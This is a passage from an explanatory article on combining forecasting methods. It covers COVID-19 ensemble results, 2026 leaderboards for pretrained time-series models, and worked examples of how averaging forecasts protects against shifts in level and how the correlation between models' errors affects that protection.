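The Hub provided a live test, because research teams had to submit their forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. Each week, its ensemble combined dozens of forecasts, including some from simulations of how infections spread, some from statistical models and some from machine-learning models.

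Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared this ensemble with 27 individual models in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*. From April 2020 to October 2021, the ensemble was the most consistently accurate forecaster of weekly deaths. Only about two-thirds of the models beat a naive baseline. Some models produced the best forecast more often than the ensemble did, but their accuracy varied widely between states and over time. The ensemble's main advantage was therefore that it was seldom among the worst.

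The Hub's researchers also tested whether giving more weight to teams with better records improved the ensemble. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States* (2023), Ray and colleagues recommend an equally weighted median as a good default because some forecasts did not match the reported data and the teams' relative accuracy was unstable. Weights based on past accuracy could help when some teams had consistently forecast well.

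A small ensemble can provide much of the benefit of combining models. *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles* (Fox et al., 2024) found that past influenza and COVID-19 ensembles needed more than three models to be reliably accurate, and that further models brought diminishing returns. The choice of models also matters. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* showed that even a less accurate model can correct the others' errors.

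The Hub's results support the claim that ensembles avoid very bad forecasts, but they can't show how much of this benefit came from mixing different kinds of model. Measuring that would have required a second ensemble of equally accurate models, all of one kind.

### The leaderboards in late 2026

Single pretrained models lead on *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks that reports skill scores relative to seasonal naive. Chronos-2 scored 47.3 for quantile forecasts and 35.5 for point forecasts. An ensemble of statistical methods, based on the sixth-placed M4 entry, scored 20.7 and 16.4. The ensemble was the best statistical entry, but combining methods did not close the gap with Chronos-2.

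The paper tested 21 models, none of them an ensemble of pretrained models. By September 2026, the leaderboard had 29 methods. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that TimesFM-3 was first, followed by two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto 2.0.

Systems that combine or choose between models lead on GIFT-Eval. In May 2026, *Toto 2.0* (2026) reported that an ensemble of ten pretrained models, weighted using FFORMA's approach, ranked first on every measure, tying on one. Five of the ten models were different sizes of Toto, which together received 39% of the weight, while Chronos-2 received 32%. A single Toto model, further trained on data that included the benchmark's training sets, came second in the average rankings.

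*TW3Cast* (Thierry and Rochet, 2026) ranked 130 entries as of 14 September 2026. The top eight were all either routers, which choose models for each dataset, or entries that their developers describe as agentic. Agentic entries use several steps, often with language models, to produce or select forecasts.

| GIFT-Eval entry | Average MASE rank |
|---|---|
| STRIDE with Synapse (first) | 14.9 |
| EXAONE-Forecast-Agent (second) | 19.2 |
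| TW3Cast (third) | 19.4 |
| Toto 2.0, further trained (23rd) | 33.8 |
| Chronos-2 (44th) | 47.2 |

TW3Cast uses a fixed table to choose a forecast for each of the 97 tasks. The forecast comes from one pretrained model given further training on related data, an equal-weights combination, or the winner of a "tournament" on recent training data. Using the tournament for every task gave an average rank of 38.0, worse than the further-trained Toto alone. So having several good models was not enough, and part of TW3Cast's lead came from the extra training.

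A large lead in average rank can also come from small differences in error. On the 70 tasks where TW3Cast did not use the tournament, its choice beat the tournament on 69, but the median reduction in MASE was only 2.0%.

These results came before many possible combinations with TimesFM-3 could be tested. Jain and Sen (2026) report in *TimesFM-3* that the model ranked first among pretrained models on three benchmarks, GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) found that it also led on most of eight types of series. But for one type in GIFT-Eval's medium-horizon tasks, Chronos-2's error was 14% lower than TimesFM-3's, so choosing between the two models could still help.

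The potential benefit of mixing methods is easy to overestimate. *Synapse* (2025) reports that in domains such as transport, the most accurate pretrained model changed at about half of all time steps, but nobody can tell which model will be best at each step until the outcome is known. *Think Before You Forecast* (2026) gives an example in which the outcome is equally likely to be 1 or −1, one method always forecasts 1, and the other always forecasts −1. Choosing the better forecast in hindsight gives no error, but the best combination that can be chosen in advance is 0, which has a squared error of 1.

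### Do statistical methods still add anything?

The pretrained ensembles at the top of GIFT-Eval aren't evidence of whether mixing different kinds of method helps. Toto's ensemble contained only pretrained models, as did the pool of six used for selection in TW3Cast's tournament. A direct test would be to add ARIMA or ETS to such a pool and check whether the combination improved.

There is some reason to expect that mixing different kinds of method would make forecasts more robust, because statistical methods and combinations of them remain competitive with pretrained models on some data. In simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, ARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's on one type of seasonal series with at least four cycles of data. On the 1,000 monthly M4 series, the four best entries from 2018 were more accurate than all five pretrained models. Their overall errors were 0.831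 to 0.849 times those of a seasonally adjusted naive forecast, compared with 0.855 for the best pretrained model, TiRex. This small lead does not establish a general advantage.

A forecaster who adds statistical methods to a pool of pretrained models should probably add more than one, because the best method varies by dataset. In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026), ARIMA was the best of four classical methods on 11 of 30 datasets, the naive forecast on seven, and ETS and XGBoost on six each. But all four had an average MASE of at least 1.41, compared with 0.88 for a small version of the pretrained model Chronos-Bolt. Weighting every method equally could therefore make the mixed pool less accurate than its pretrained members alone.

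### Protection against a shift in level

Hendry and Clements (2002) explain in *Pooling of Forecasts* why combining forecasts can help when the average level of a variable suddenly changes. Suppose a shop's sales depend equally on the number of passers-by and on a competitor's price. One model uses only the number of passers-by and the other only the price. The two inputs are independent and each has a variance of 1, while unpredictable changes in sales have a variance of 0.16.

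If the competitor's average price rises by s, the price model adjusts its forecast but the passers-by model misses the full effect. The mean squared errors are:

- price model: 0.16 + 1
- passers-by model: 0.16 + 1 + s²
- average of the two: 0.16 + (2 + s²)/4

| Rise in the competitor's price | Price model | Passers-by model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 2.16 | 0.91 |
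| 2 | 1.16 | 5.16 | 1.66 |

After a small shift, the average still beats both models. After a large one, the price model alone is better, but the shop couldn't have known in advance which input would change. If a shift of 2 is equally likely in either input, each model has an expected error of 3.16, compared with 1.66 for the average. Hendry and Clements call this insurance. In their simulations, where the models were fitted to 20 observations, the average had similar errors of 0.95 for a shift of 1 and 1.76 for a shift of 2.

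Learned weights can reduce this protection. A model may have a good record only because an input it leaves out has not shifted yet. The forecaster then gives the model a large weight just before it fails.

Correcting a forecast for its average past error sometimes works as well as combining it with another. Hendry and Clements re-examined Bates and Granger's forecasts of output from Britain's gas, electricity and water industries. An exponential trend had a total squared error of 84.4 and a linear trend 263.3. Combining them, with 16% of the weight on the linear trend, lowered the error to 78.8. But when Hendry and Clements corrected each forecast for its average past error, the exponential trend's error fell to 77.0 on its own, and giving the linear trend any positive weight raised it. The original combination had worked because one method tended to forecast too high and the other too low.

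### When all the methods fail together

Combining methods does not protect against errors in the first month of a change that none of them can predict. Suppose monthly sales vary independently around 100 units with a standard deviation of 4, then fall permanently to an average of 80. One method forecasts the long-run average, which stays close to 100 for some time. The other is the naive method. The table gives their expected squared errors.

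| Period | Long-run average | Naive | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 16 | 32 | 20 |
| First month after the fall | 416 | 432 | 420 |
| Second month after the fall | 416 | 32 | 120 |

In the first month, both methods forecast about 20 units too many, so their average is also about 20 units too high. The combination helps from the second month, when the naive forecast is based on an observation at the new level.

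A pruning rule could easily have removed the naive method before the fall, when it was less accurate and added no information. Bates and Granger's formula would have given it a weight of zero. Keeping it with equal weight raised the squared error by 4 each month but lowered it by 296 in the second month after the fall, enough to offset 74 months of slightly worse forecasts. More generally, Hendry and Clements argue that when shifts are possible, a method that looks redundant may later become the best one.

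Pretrained models can also err in the same direction. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated growth that had levelled off near 200 and asked three pretrained models to forecast 48 steps ahead. All three predicted a decline. By the last step, their mean forecasts were 128 for TimesFM-3, 98 for TimesFM-2.5 and 146 for Chronos-2. Their average is 124 and their median is 128. Adding a naive forecast of 200 with equal weight would raise the average only to 143, because the three pretrained models would still have three-quarters of the weight.

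*Nexus* (2026) found that the errors of pretrained models had average correlations between 0.86 and 0.94 in every domain it tested. If the models were unbiased and equally accurate, averaging any number of them could remove at most 6% to 14% of the error variance. The paper attributes the similarity to the models' reliance on the same past numbers. The Nexus method also uses text about events. For weather and electricity, the correlations between its event-based forecasts and those of the pretrained models were only 0.31 to 0.51. In financial markets, where the text gave little indication of future prices, the correlations remained high. Adding a model that uses different information may therefore make an ensemble more robust than adding another that uses the same history.

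### Varying diversity while holding accuracy fixed

To measure the effect of diversity alone, researchers would need to compare pools whose members are equally accurate but whose errors are correlated to different degrees. Few experiments do this. For example, Bosch and colleagues removed the five best models from their pool, which changed both the accuracy and the diversity of its members.

Hendry and Clements' simulations include such a comparison, although that was not their purpose. In the shop example, suppose the number of passers-by varies more than before, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and its correlation with the competitor's price is either 0.75 or −0.75. The competitor's average price then rises. The table gives the mean squared errors.

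| Rise in price | Correlation between inputs | Price model | Passers-by model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 2.52 | 1.64 | 0.31 |
| 1 | −0.75 | 2.54 | 1.64 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 6.50 | 4.64 | 0.37 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 6.52 | 4.65 | 5.38 |

The correlation between the inputs hardly changes the accuracy of either model, but it greatly changes the error of their average. When the correlation is positive, the price model's estimate of the effect of price includes some of the effect of passers-by. It therefore forecasts too many sales when the price rises, while the passers-by model forecasts too few. When the correlation is negative, the price model's estimate of the effect of price is close to zero, so both forecasts are too low.

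Forecasters could have detected this difference in a validation window before the shift. By Hendry and Clements' formulas, the correlation between the models' errors would have been about −0.4 in the favourable case and 0.8 in the other. The warning may be less clear in real data, because a future shift can affect the methods differently from past fluctuations.

Outside forecasting, *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) cites work by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues in which combining models with complementary features also improved performance, even though one model was less accurate alone. But choosing methods from different families does not guarantee this benefit. In the RAD tests on 103,826 series, the mixed pool was less accurate than the exponential smoothing pool before pruning and almost exactly as accurate afterwards.
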